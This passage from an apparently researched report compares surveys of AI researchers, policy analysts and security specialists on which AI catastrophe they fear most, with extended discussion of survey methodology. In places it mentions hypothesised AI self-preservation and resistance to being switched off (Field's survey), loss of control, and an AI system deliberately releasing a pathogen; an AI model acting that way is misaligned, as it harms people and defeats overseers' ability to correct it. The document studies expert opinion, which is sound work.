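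Because of the one-hour rule, respondents who skipped different scenarios may have divided their 100% among different lists, so their percentages may not be comparable. Ratios are more suitable here. *Compositional data analysis* (2021) explains that the ratio between two components stays the same when others are added or removed. In the earlier example of two researchers with identical beliefs, both gave war half as much as superintelligence, even though one skipped two scenarios.

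Log-ratios have drawbacks of their own. Zero has no logarithm, so if a respondent gives war 0%, researchers must replace it with a small number. Choosing 0.1% instead of 1% moves the log-ratio by 2.3, over three times the difference between the two groups in the table. Small answers also have a large effect, since going from 1% to 2% changes the log-ratio as much as going from 20% to 40%. In the 2020 survey, 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and people are not good at telling 1% from 2%.

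*Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (Firth and Sammut, 2023) suggests modelling the shares directly instead of transforming them first. *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* (Tomova, Walmsley and colleagues, 2025) tested several approaches on simulated data with a known right answer. Each did well when its assumptions matched how the data were generated. That study used shares to predict a health outcome, whereas here profession would predict the shares, but the lesson probably carries over. Plain percentages are the natural choice if a profession adds a few points to a scenario's share, and log-ratios are if it multiplies the odds. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for AI researchers, so a careful analysis would report both.

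### A larger share of a smaller risk

Log-ratios can't recover the overall chance of catastrophe, which the shares leave out. In the example above, the shares and log-ratios would have been the same if the policy researchers had instead agreed with the technical researchers on 6% for alignment failure but thought war, misuse and other causes twice as likely, at 2%, 2% and 4%.

Rankings can also mislead, because one group can rank a scenario higher than another group does and still think it less likely. Suppose the technical group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and gives war a 10% share of that chance, while the policy group puts the chance at 10% and gives war a 15% share. If both give misuse a 12% share, the policy group ranks war above misuse and the technical group ranks it below. Yet the technical group puts the absolute probability of a catastrophic AI-related war at 2%,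 and the policy group puts it at 1.5%.

Professions can easily differ by this much in their overall estimates. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* cites a 2012–2014 survey in which people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe, while people in ordinary technical AI research gave about 7%. That gap would outweigh the difference between a 10% share and a 15% share.

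The 2020 survey asked for the overall chance as well as the shares, so the organisers could have calculated absolute probabilities by multiplying each person's two answers before averaging. Suppose one technical researcher puts the overall chance at 1% and gives war 18% of it, and another says 39% and 2%. Their averages are 20% and 10%, which suggests a 2% chance of a catastrophic war. But the first researcher's answers imply a 0.18% chance and the second's imply 0.78%, which average 0.48%. Published averages for the two questions therefore aren't enough to calculate absolute probabilities, even if someone breaks them down by profession.

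Absolute probabilities vary more from person to person than shares do, and a few people with very high overall estimates could determine their group's average. Detecting a gap between groups in absolute probability would probably take an even larger sample, though the gap would be more useful to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a war.

### Separating profession from selection

Even if a survey of thousands found a clear gap between occupations after careful adjustment for other differences, it would not show whether the work had changed people's views or people had chosen work that suited views they already held, which is a form of selection. Better study designs can help distinguish the two.

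One way to measure an effect of occupation is to ask the same people the same questions every year and compare those who move from technical work to policy with those who stay in technical work. If policy work makes people give war a larger share, that share should rise more among the movers after they change jobs than among the stayers over the same period. The comparison is necessary because a crisis over Taiwan, for example, might raise the share in both groups.

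This design compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so it needs fewer people to change profession than a single survey needs in each group. If answers correlate at 0.7 from one year to the next and have a standard deviation of 18 points, about 60 people changing profession would be enough to detect a 5-point change, provided that far more people stayed in theirs. But if one researcher in twenty changes profession each year, the survey would have to follow 300 people for four years to observe 60 changes.

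Participants would also drop out. Saeri and colleagues, who recommend repeated elicitation to track how judgements change as AI advances, lost 21% of their participants over three rounds in a single autumn. A study lasting years would lose more, and people who changed jobs would be harder to reach because their old work email addresses would stop working.

A more serious problem is that people may change jobs because they have changed their minds. An engineer who becomes convinced that war is the main danger has a good reason to move into policy. Surveying the engineer every year can show whether the share they assign to war rose before or after the move, and the new job didn't cause a rise that came before it. A stronger test would compare the winners and losers of a fellowship lottery among qualified applicants, since the two groups would start with similar views on average.

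A cheaper method is to use matched samples, pairing each policy researcher with a technical researcher of the same age, country, seniority, years in the field and community. This avoids some of the assumptions of regression, and it makes a lack of overlap obvious, because some people will have no match. Matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded. For example, two physicists of the same age may have joined the same community in the same year, but one might have gone into policy rather than alignment research because they were already more worried about war. Asking people to recall which scenario worried them most before they took the job would help a little, though memories tend to drift towards present opinions.

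Nemet and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their finding about interviews, because experts willing to be interviewed in person may already have had a broader view of uncertainty. The researchers called for experiments to test the results.

Researchers cannot randomly assign experts to professions, but they can randomly assign them different versions of a survey question, and the list of options is a good first thing to vary. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) reports five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards an equal split among the options they saw. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related work, also found support for the effect but concluded that it depended more on context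 than expected.

Three of the six named options in the 2020 survey were alignment failures. An equal split would have given them 50% in total, which is also what the median respondent gave. That may be a coincidence, since almost nobody split their answers equally. But if technical researchers knew the alignment scenarios better and policy researchers knew war better, the list would have influenced the two groups' answers by different amounts, which could explain some of the gap between them.

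To check, organisers could show a random half of each profession a single option for alignment failure and the other half all three. If the gap between the professions stays about the same, the list probably isn't responsible for it. They could also vary the descriptions, for example by giving half the respondents the influence-seeking scenario in the language of alignment research and the other half the same events in the style of a defence ministry briefing. These tests would show how much of the gap came from how the question was asked, but not whether the rest came from selection. They would also need a large sample, because detecting a 5-point change in a gap takes four times as many people as detecting a 5-point gap. With the same assumptions as before, that is about 1,600 respondents.

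## Do other surveys find the same split between technical and policy people?

To repeat the 2020 comparison, a survey has to ask both technical and policy people to weigh one scenario against another. Other surveys tend either to compare professions but ask about only one kind of catastrophe, or to cover many dangers but question only technical people.

### Technical safety and strategy researchers in 2021

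Rob Bensinger ran his survey in May 2021, nine months after the 2020 one. He contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. Respondents could tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another if they had done a lot of governance research or strategy analysis.

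Bensinger asked two questions about the chance that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", which is close to alignment failure. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to the first question ranged from about 2% to 98%.

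He plotted the technical and strategy researchers on separate charts and left the analysis to others, but one of his checks allows a rough comparison. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. Among respondents who named one of those organisations and had ticked at least one box, 11 of 19 did. Ten of the 15 technical safety researchers were above 10%. That leaves four people who had ticked strategy, and only one of them was above 10%.

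That fits the 2020 pattern, with technical people more worried about alignment, but four people is a very small sample. If you picked four of the 19 at random, one or none would be above 10% about 18% of the time. A slightly lower cut-off could also have shrunk or removed the gap, because three strategy researchers in the full survey gave 10%, or very close to it, for both questions.

Answers differed more by employer than by profession. Respondents at OpenAI averaged 21% on the second question, far below the 80% average at MIRI, although both organisations are largely technical.

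Bensinger's survey measures respondents' estimates of one kind of risk, not how they rank several. A strategy researcher who gives alignment failure a 10% chance may think war is far more likely, or may think AI is fairly safe overall.

His respondents also disagreed about where technical problems end and political ones begin. One gave 26% to the first question and 66% to the second, partly because alignment could fail for political reasons: whoever builds advanced AI might implement a solution badly or not at all, and competition might lead to disaster if alignment makes systems less capable. Another thought the first question could include nuclear war and authoritarianism, since a massive technical research effort might have prevented them.

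The median for the second question was 30%, compared with the 10% that respondents to the 2020 survey gave for all AI catastrophes combined. Clarke, who had helped run the 2020 survey, had predicted medians of 5% for both of Bensinger's questions. The difference between the surveys probably comes partly from who replied and partly from the wording. Even a wonderful future might count as "drastically less than it could have been" if a much better one had been possible, and one respondent said they would have given a lower number if the question had covered only terrible futures. Two surveys of overlapping communities differed by 20 points, so a five-point gap between professions could easily come from small differences in who answered and how they read the question.

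### What most AI researchers worry about

Most technical people do not work on safety. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed survey responses collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. About 77% of them worked in universities or research organisations. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

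| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. The share who worry most about AI getting out of control could be higher, because alignment and disempowerment have their own categories. Together the three come to at most 8.4%, or less if some answers were counted in more than one category.

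Deliberate harm is also hard to measure with these categories. The "malicious use" category matches what this report calls misuse, while the "misuse" category is supposed to cover mistakes and poor judgement. But the team's example of "misuse" is a worry about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. The share of people worried about deliberate harm is therefore probably between 10.6% and 20.5%, which is higher than the share worried about loss of control on any reasonable count.

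This looks like the opposite of the 2020 pattern, in which technical people leaned towards alignment failure. But the 2020 survey asked only about existential catastrophes, while respondents here could name a worry of any size, so someone who wrote "malicious use" may have been thinking of something as minor as phishing emails.

The 2020 survey's technical respondents also differed from ordinary AI researchers in that they had chosen to work on catastrophic risk. Even among ordinary researchers, concerns varied with what they expected from the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was inevitable. Of those who thought so, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10% against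 2%).

The reported differences between sectors concern subjects other than catastrophe. Researchers in companies worried more than others about hype and jobs, and less than university researchers about the environment. Sector is only a rough measure of occupation, but there is no sign here that company and university researchers fear different catastrophes.

### Open and closed questions

Surveys that give respondents a list of dangers get very different results. In 2023, AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, asked AI researchers about eleven scenarios and "other". According to AI Impacts, at least a third of respondents thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between a third and a half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad.

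These figures are compatible with the 3%. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to fill the internet with misinformation. All 100 might write "misinformation" when asked for their main worry. A survey that asked how likely extinction is would still find that every one of them saw a serious risk, even though none named it as their main worry.

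O’Donovan and colleagues also asked the same respondents a closed question, so the effect is visible within a single survey. When people could tick negative effects on a list, the top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open answers, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data. Many researchers objected to how companies use people's data, but few considered it the worst thing about AI.

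Asking people to pick several items from a list is a compromise between the two methods. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose their top three concerns from 24 risks, and only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

Naming a cause can also raise people's probability estimates. In one version of its extinction question, AI Impacts asked for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In another, it asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would do so. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports 2023 medians of 10% for the second and 5% for the first. Perhaps describing a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

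The same thing may have happened in 2020, when the organisers described three alignment failures in detail. Their closed list probably also reduced differences between professions, because everyone, including engineers who wouldn't have thought of war themselves, had to consider it. With an open question, people are more likely to mention what they have been working on recently, so I would expect a larger gap between technical and policy researchers, but O’Donovan and colleagues had no separate policy group to compare.

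### The argument over extinction probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts is asking the wrong question. They object that it treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, when nobody knows how to calculate the odds of extinction. They think asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are and leaves out people who think about risk in other ways. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

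Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, had already answered several of these objections in the FAQ, after the team released earlier results in 2025. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up is acting on some view of the future. She thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones.

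The two sides also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts gives a response rate of 15% for its 2023 survey and 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%. Both figures for the second survey are correct, because about 7.6% of the people invited started it and about 4% were included in the analysis. The 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so it is fairer to compare it with the 7.6%. The AI Impacts response rate is still about twice as high.

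A low response rate matters most if worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts kept the topic vague in its invitation, and Grace looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers didn't produce the headline result.

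It doesn't show what the respondents were imagining, as Grace concedes. Some wrote in dangers other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other problems. So I think both sides are largely right. Many AI researchers see a real chance of extinction or something comparable, but most of them worry more about something else. Neither finding shows how they would divide that chance among war, misuse and alignment failure.

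### Tools and agents

Safety researchers are much more worried than other technical people, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that this is because they have a different idea of what AI is. For the paper, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 responded. Their opinions formed two clusters. People in one tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself.

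Safety researchers were more likely to be in the second cluster. These are average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe is overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
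| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry people mostly gave similar answers, but safety researchers differed from both by more than a point on the first three statements. A survey that combines all three groups as "technical" could therefore get very different results depending on how many safety researchers it includes.

Only seven safety researchers seem to have given these ratings, though, since all of their averages are sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example). The gap on the first statement is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger problem is that most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field did the study, so they may share views that safety researchers elsewhere don't.

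Field also asked how well people knew certain AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers may explain some of the correlation, since they know the vocabulary and are also very worried.

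Field suspects that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. But people who are already worried may equally be more likely to seek them out. He had respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random, including one on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, a clear introduction should probably have had more effect.

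Field's survey had no policy group and didn't ask people to compare alignment failure with war or misuse, so its results can't confirm or refute the 2020 split. They do make it risky to apply that split to technical people in general.

### The expert panel and the latest AI Impacts survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, including both technical and non-technical people (Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*). This makes it a promising place to look for differences between professions.

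The scenarios in LEAP describe slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, not routes to catastrophe. The answers are also easy to misread. For example, the report's figure of 23% for rapid progress looked like an ordinary probability. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the report to make clear that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose that description in 2030.

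The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's 2026 forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities, comparing experts with the public and with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article. Separating the answers of engineers and policy analysts would show whether one group thinks AI is more dangerous, but not whether they fear different scenarios, because the question specifies a death toll but not a cause.

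The latest AI Impacts survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the same limitation and also lacks a policy group. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The organisers invited people who had published in the same six venues used for the 2023 survey, so the sample would include policy researchers only if they had published there.

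Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to.

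The 2023 survey allows one comparison by workplace. Respondents in industry and academia both had median estimates of at least 5%. Like the sector results from O'Donovan and colleagues, this compares technical people with other technical people.

### Machine-learning researchers and war

An older survey gives some idea of how technical people think about war. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each researcher rated the importance of managing five issues, chosen at random from a list of 13, on a scale from 0 to 3. Most issues scored around 2.5. Reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI scored lowest, at 1.77, although the American public had given it 2.52.

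This wasn't because the researchers trusted the armed forces to handle it. Those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 out of 3, about half the public's rating of 1.56. Most (58%) strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation worked on them.

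The low score for US-China competition fits the idea that technical people worry less about war. So does O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, in which 0.2% of respondents mentioned geopolitics. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that the low US-China score may be due to the wording of their question. They asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage each issue carefully, and a researcher could fear a war with China without expecting tech companies to prevent it.

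Ratings also varied with where researchers had studied. Those who had been undergraduates in China rated the issue 2.26, and those who had studied in Europe rated it 1.59. That gap is nearly as large as the one between researchers and the American public.

### How well the results match

| Survey | What it measured | Match with the 2020 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | Chance of alignment failure, among technical and strategy researchers | Agrees, on very few answers |
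| Zhang and colleagues | Importance of 13 issues, among machine-learning researchers | Agrees about war, but with no policy group |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Main worry of any size, among AI researchers | Disagrees about misuse, agrees about war |
| Field | Seriousness of catastrophic risk, among technical people | Cannot test it |
| LEAP | AI progress and the chance of mass death, among mixed experts | Cannot test it |
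| AI Impacts, 2024 | Chance of extinction or similar, among AI researchers | Cannot test it |

The most consistent result is that technical people give war low priority, but without a policy group to compare them with, this doesn't show a split. Policy researchers might also have put US-China competition near the bottom of that list, or written about misinformation when asked for their main worry.

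The leaning towards alignment failure seems specific to safety researchers rather than shared by technical people in general. If the 2020 split is real, it is probably between two kinds of AI risk specialist. Deliberate misuse is a better guess than alignment failure for what a typical machine-learning engineer fears most.

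## How do specialists in war, weapons and cyber security see AI catastrophe?

None of these surveys has separate results for people who work on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, military strategy or cyber security. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked some of these specialists how dangerous AI is, and others how AI changes the dangers in their own field. Neither set of answers shows whether they would rank AI-related war and misuse above alignment failure, as their focus on war and weapons might suggest, or how they would divide the probability of an AI catastrophe among the three.

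### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

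Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams, each of which wrote a shared page with the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so they mostly paid for other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct guesses about what other participants would forecast.

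To count as a catastrophe, an event had to kill more than 10% of all people within five years, which today would mean about 800 million deaths. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe, since even the Black Death took decades.

The organisers asked about pathogens, unlike the other dangers, only in private surveys before and after the tournament, because they worried that a debate about how a pathogen could kill most of humanity might spread dangerous information. The biological specialists therefore never had to defend their estimates of catastrophe and extinction to the superforecasters.

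### How each field rated its own danger

These are the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. Each figure in the second column comes only from specialists in that danger.

| Cause of extinction | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |

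The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but nuclear specialists' estimates for nuclear war were higher than the superforecasters' by almost the same ratio as AI specialists' estimates for AI.

The ratio for pathogens is far larger, but only seven biological specialists answered the final survey. If they were a random sample of their field, a 95% interval for the field's median would run from their lowest answer to their highest. The AI figure comes from about 29 people. The nuclear figure comes from about 14, so its interval would still run roughly from the fourth lowest answer to the fourth highest, and the nuclear specialists' answers differed by factors of a hundred or more.

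Different people supplied each figure in the specialists' column, so its order of AI first, pathogens second and nuclear war third is not a ranking that any one group gave. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, says that every type of group in the tournament thought pathogens the least likely of the three to cause catastrophe or extinction. For extinction, that doesn't match the medians in the table, where the biological specialists gave pathogens a higher number than the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war. With groups this small, a few different answers could reverse the order.

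The institute's main results combine nuclear and biological specialists' forecasts about AI with those of other experts from outside the AI field, so a nuclear strategist's forecast goes into the same median as a virologist's, and neither group has a separate figure. The individual answers are public, so someone could calculate separate figures, but these would still be estimates for AI as a whole because the headline questions didn't distinguish a takeover by misaligned systems from a war or terrorist attack that AI made possible.

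The superforecasters gave a complete ranking, and it depends on the death toll. They thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill a billion people and leave survivors on remote islands. Alexander suggests that participants gave AI the highest extinction risk because it could deliberately hunt survivors down. If security specialists reason the same way, they could rank nuclear war above AI in a survey about a million deaths and below it in a survey about extinction.

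The organisers also asked participants to divide money and researchers' time among the dangers. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share in almost every version of the question. The exception was that superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the most when dividing 50 billion dollars in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Perhaps they thought nuclear war was the larger problem but AI was neglected in the real world. These results combine all the experts, so the nuclear specialists may have divided the money differently.

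People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, which counts against a strong link between field and ranking. If specialists mainly gave high estimates for their own subject and low ones for the others, that correlation should be weak or negative. But the superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts for all three dangers, so combining the two groups would produce some correlation even if there were none among the experts.

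### Who counted as a specialist

The tournament started with 14 "biorisk experts". Eight were graduate students and four were policy researchers. The others included doctors and a professor, and some people had more than one role. Six worked on health security, two on technology policy, two on forecasting infectious diseases and four on computational or laboratory biology. In an occupational survey, the two in technology policy might have been grouped with the governance researchers.

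The biorisk experts were also not typical of people who work on biological threats. The institute recruited some of its experts through the Effective Altruism Forum and organisations that study existential risk. About 42% of all experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about human extinction. The organisers said they would expect their biorisk experts to be more worried about catastrophe than people at a global health security conference.

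This makes the tournament a poor guide to what an ordinary weapons inspector or vaccine researcher thinks. It may also hide differences between professions, because a nuclear strategist and an alignment researcher who go to the same meetups have probably heard the same arguments about AI. Most strategists who have never heard those arguments did not take part in the tournament.

Dropout may also have affected the results. Readers of the report noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that spending months forecasting the end of the world is a stranger choice for a working scientist than for a hobbyist forecaster, so the scientists who stayed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If such people are more easily persuaded by arguments about something that has never happened, that would raise their estimates for AI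 in particular.

It is also unclear how much the AI specialists knew about modern AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was already worried about AI, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He thought the organisers had chosen experts because they had respectable publications on a catastrophic risk. The tournament took place before ChatGPT. Alexander reports that the institute asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and that most had not changed their minds.

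People also find it hard to express very small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, the institute asked for the chance of extinction either as a percentage or as odds, with examples of rare events. The median answer was about a million times lower when given as odds. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject. A nuclear specialist who had never considered AI might be closer to the public when answering the AI question.

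By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concludes that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well. The groups often agreed about the near future. For example, both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. So there is no good reason yet to trust the specialists' higher estimates of extinction risk over the superforecasters' lower ones, or the reverse.

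### Nuclear specialists

The nuclear questions in the tournament were mostly about nuclear weapons themselves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, they included the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or 2030, and signs of proliferation.

In a later study, Open Nuclear Network (2024), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts and superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe was, defined as one causing more than 10 million deaths. It also asked about the risk from particular groups of adversaries, how a catastrophe might happen and which policies participants favored. The median probability of a catastrophe by 2045 was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

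These respondents weren't choosing among AI scenarios. Suppose a nuclear specialist believes AI will shorten the time leaders have to decide whether a warning is real, so she raises her estimate of nuclear war from 4% to 5%. The study would record only the 5%, and nobody could tell from it that she attributed one percentage point to AI. Even if they could, they wouldn't know whether she considered alignment failure more or less likely than 1%.

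### Biosecurity specialists

Biosecurity specialists have answered questions about AI directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the institute's memo on the study, they estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

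The median specialist put that risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when specialists assumed that large language models had reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If the risk stayed the same each year, 0.3% would add up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% to about 14%.

This large effect shows that these specialists take misuse of AI seriously, but it is weak evidence of how they rank AI catastrophe scenarios. The question covered only one form of misuse, and "human-caused" could also include an accident. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was thousands of times higher than the death toll in the question. Someone could believe that AI makes a deadly epidemic five times as likely and still think that a misaligned system is the most likely way for AI to destroy civilisation.

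In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models helps people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, which suggests that AI had helped less than they expected.

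Forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Laboratory skill isn't enough to cause an epidemic, since someone must also want to cause one. In the 2022 tournament, many participants doubted that states or terrorists would choose a biological weapon, because it is hard to aim and other weapons are available. Others pointed out that a state without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, and that a group hoping to kill as many people as possible wouldn't care about aim. An estimate of misuse therefore depends on beliefs about motives as well as about AI, and virologists have no special knowledge of terrorists' motives.

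Once respondents knew the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved noticeably closer together. In the 2022 tournament, months of argument had barely changed anyone's estimates. The experimental evidence probably explains the difference, and it is hard to imagine a similar experiment to test whether AI would cause a war between great powers.

Williams notes that specialists in the tournament gave higher estimates than superforecasters of the overall danger from pathogens, particularly engineered ones. She finds this puzzling because the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific routes, such as a laboratory leak or a biological weapon. She suggests that some people may not have connected their answers to the two kinds of question. Alternatively, the specialists may have been thinking of routes the organisers hadn't asked about, such as an AI system releasing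 a pathogen on purpose. In that case, their estimates for pathogens would partly reflect the risk of alignment failure.

### Defence and cyber specialists

The evidence for a distinctive ranking is weakest for defence and cyber security specialists. The tournament's main questions were about nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI, so none centred on the expertise of cyber security specialists or experts on conventional war. The biological study recruited biologists and biosecurity experts. None of these studies can show whether cyber security specialists worry about the same AI scenarios as military planners.

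Claims about how these professions see AI catastrophe are mostly inferred from their subject matter. Davis and CNAS write about military AI, which shows that they think the subject is worth studying and know something about it. Their publications don't show how probable they think other scenarios are, so they aren't evidence that defence specialists consider war the most serious one.

The inference is especially doubtful for cyber security. Specialists might rank misuse first because criminals and governments can use AI to attack computer systems. But keeping an AI system on the computers it is supposed to run on is also a security problem, and people who have spent years watching defences fail may find loss of control easy to believe in. Defence specialists could also rank either one first. One who worries about automated weapons might fear that a rival state will use them effectively, or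 that the weapons will do something their own side never intended.

A direct test would give nuclear, biological, defence and cyber specialists the same list of AI scenarios and the same definition of catastrophe, and report each group's answers separately. The 272-expert Delphi study comes closer to this than the tournament, because it covered 24 AI risks and recorded participants' areas of expertise.

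The lack of such a test also makes the 2020 survey harder to interpret. The survey may have reached some biosecurity specialists, as Bensinger guessed. If Alexander's "policy" group included them, a few security specialists could account for the group's extra concern about war and misuse, and the people who study AI laws and institutions may have ranked the scenarios much as the technical researchers did.

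## Do experts rate the risks they specialise in as the worst?

To test whether experts rate the risks they specialise in as worse, researchers need to compare specialists' answers about a risk with those of other experts. In the 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts said which of 24 AI risks they knew about, and all of them could name the three that concerned them most. But only those who said they knew about a risk rated its severity, so specialists' severity ratings cannot be compared with outsiders'. The published results therefore leave the question open, although the underlying data might answer part of it.

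### The panel and its task

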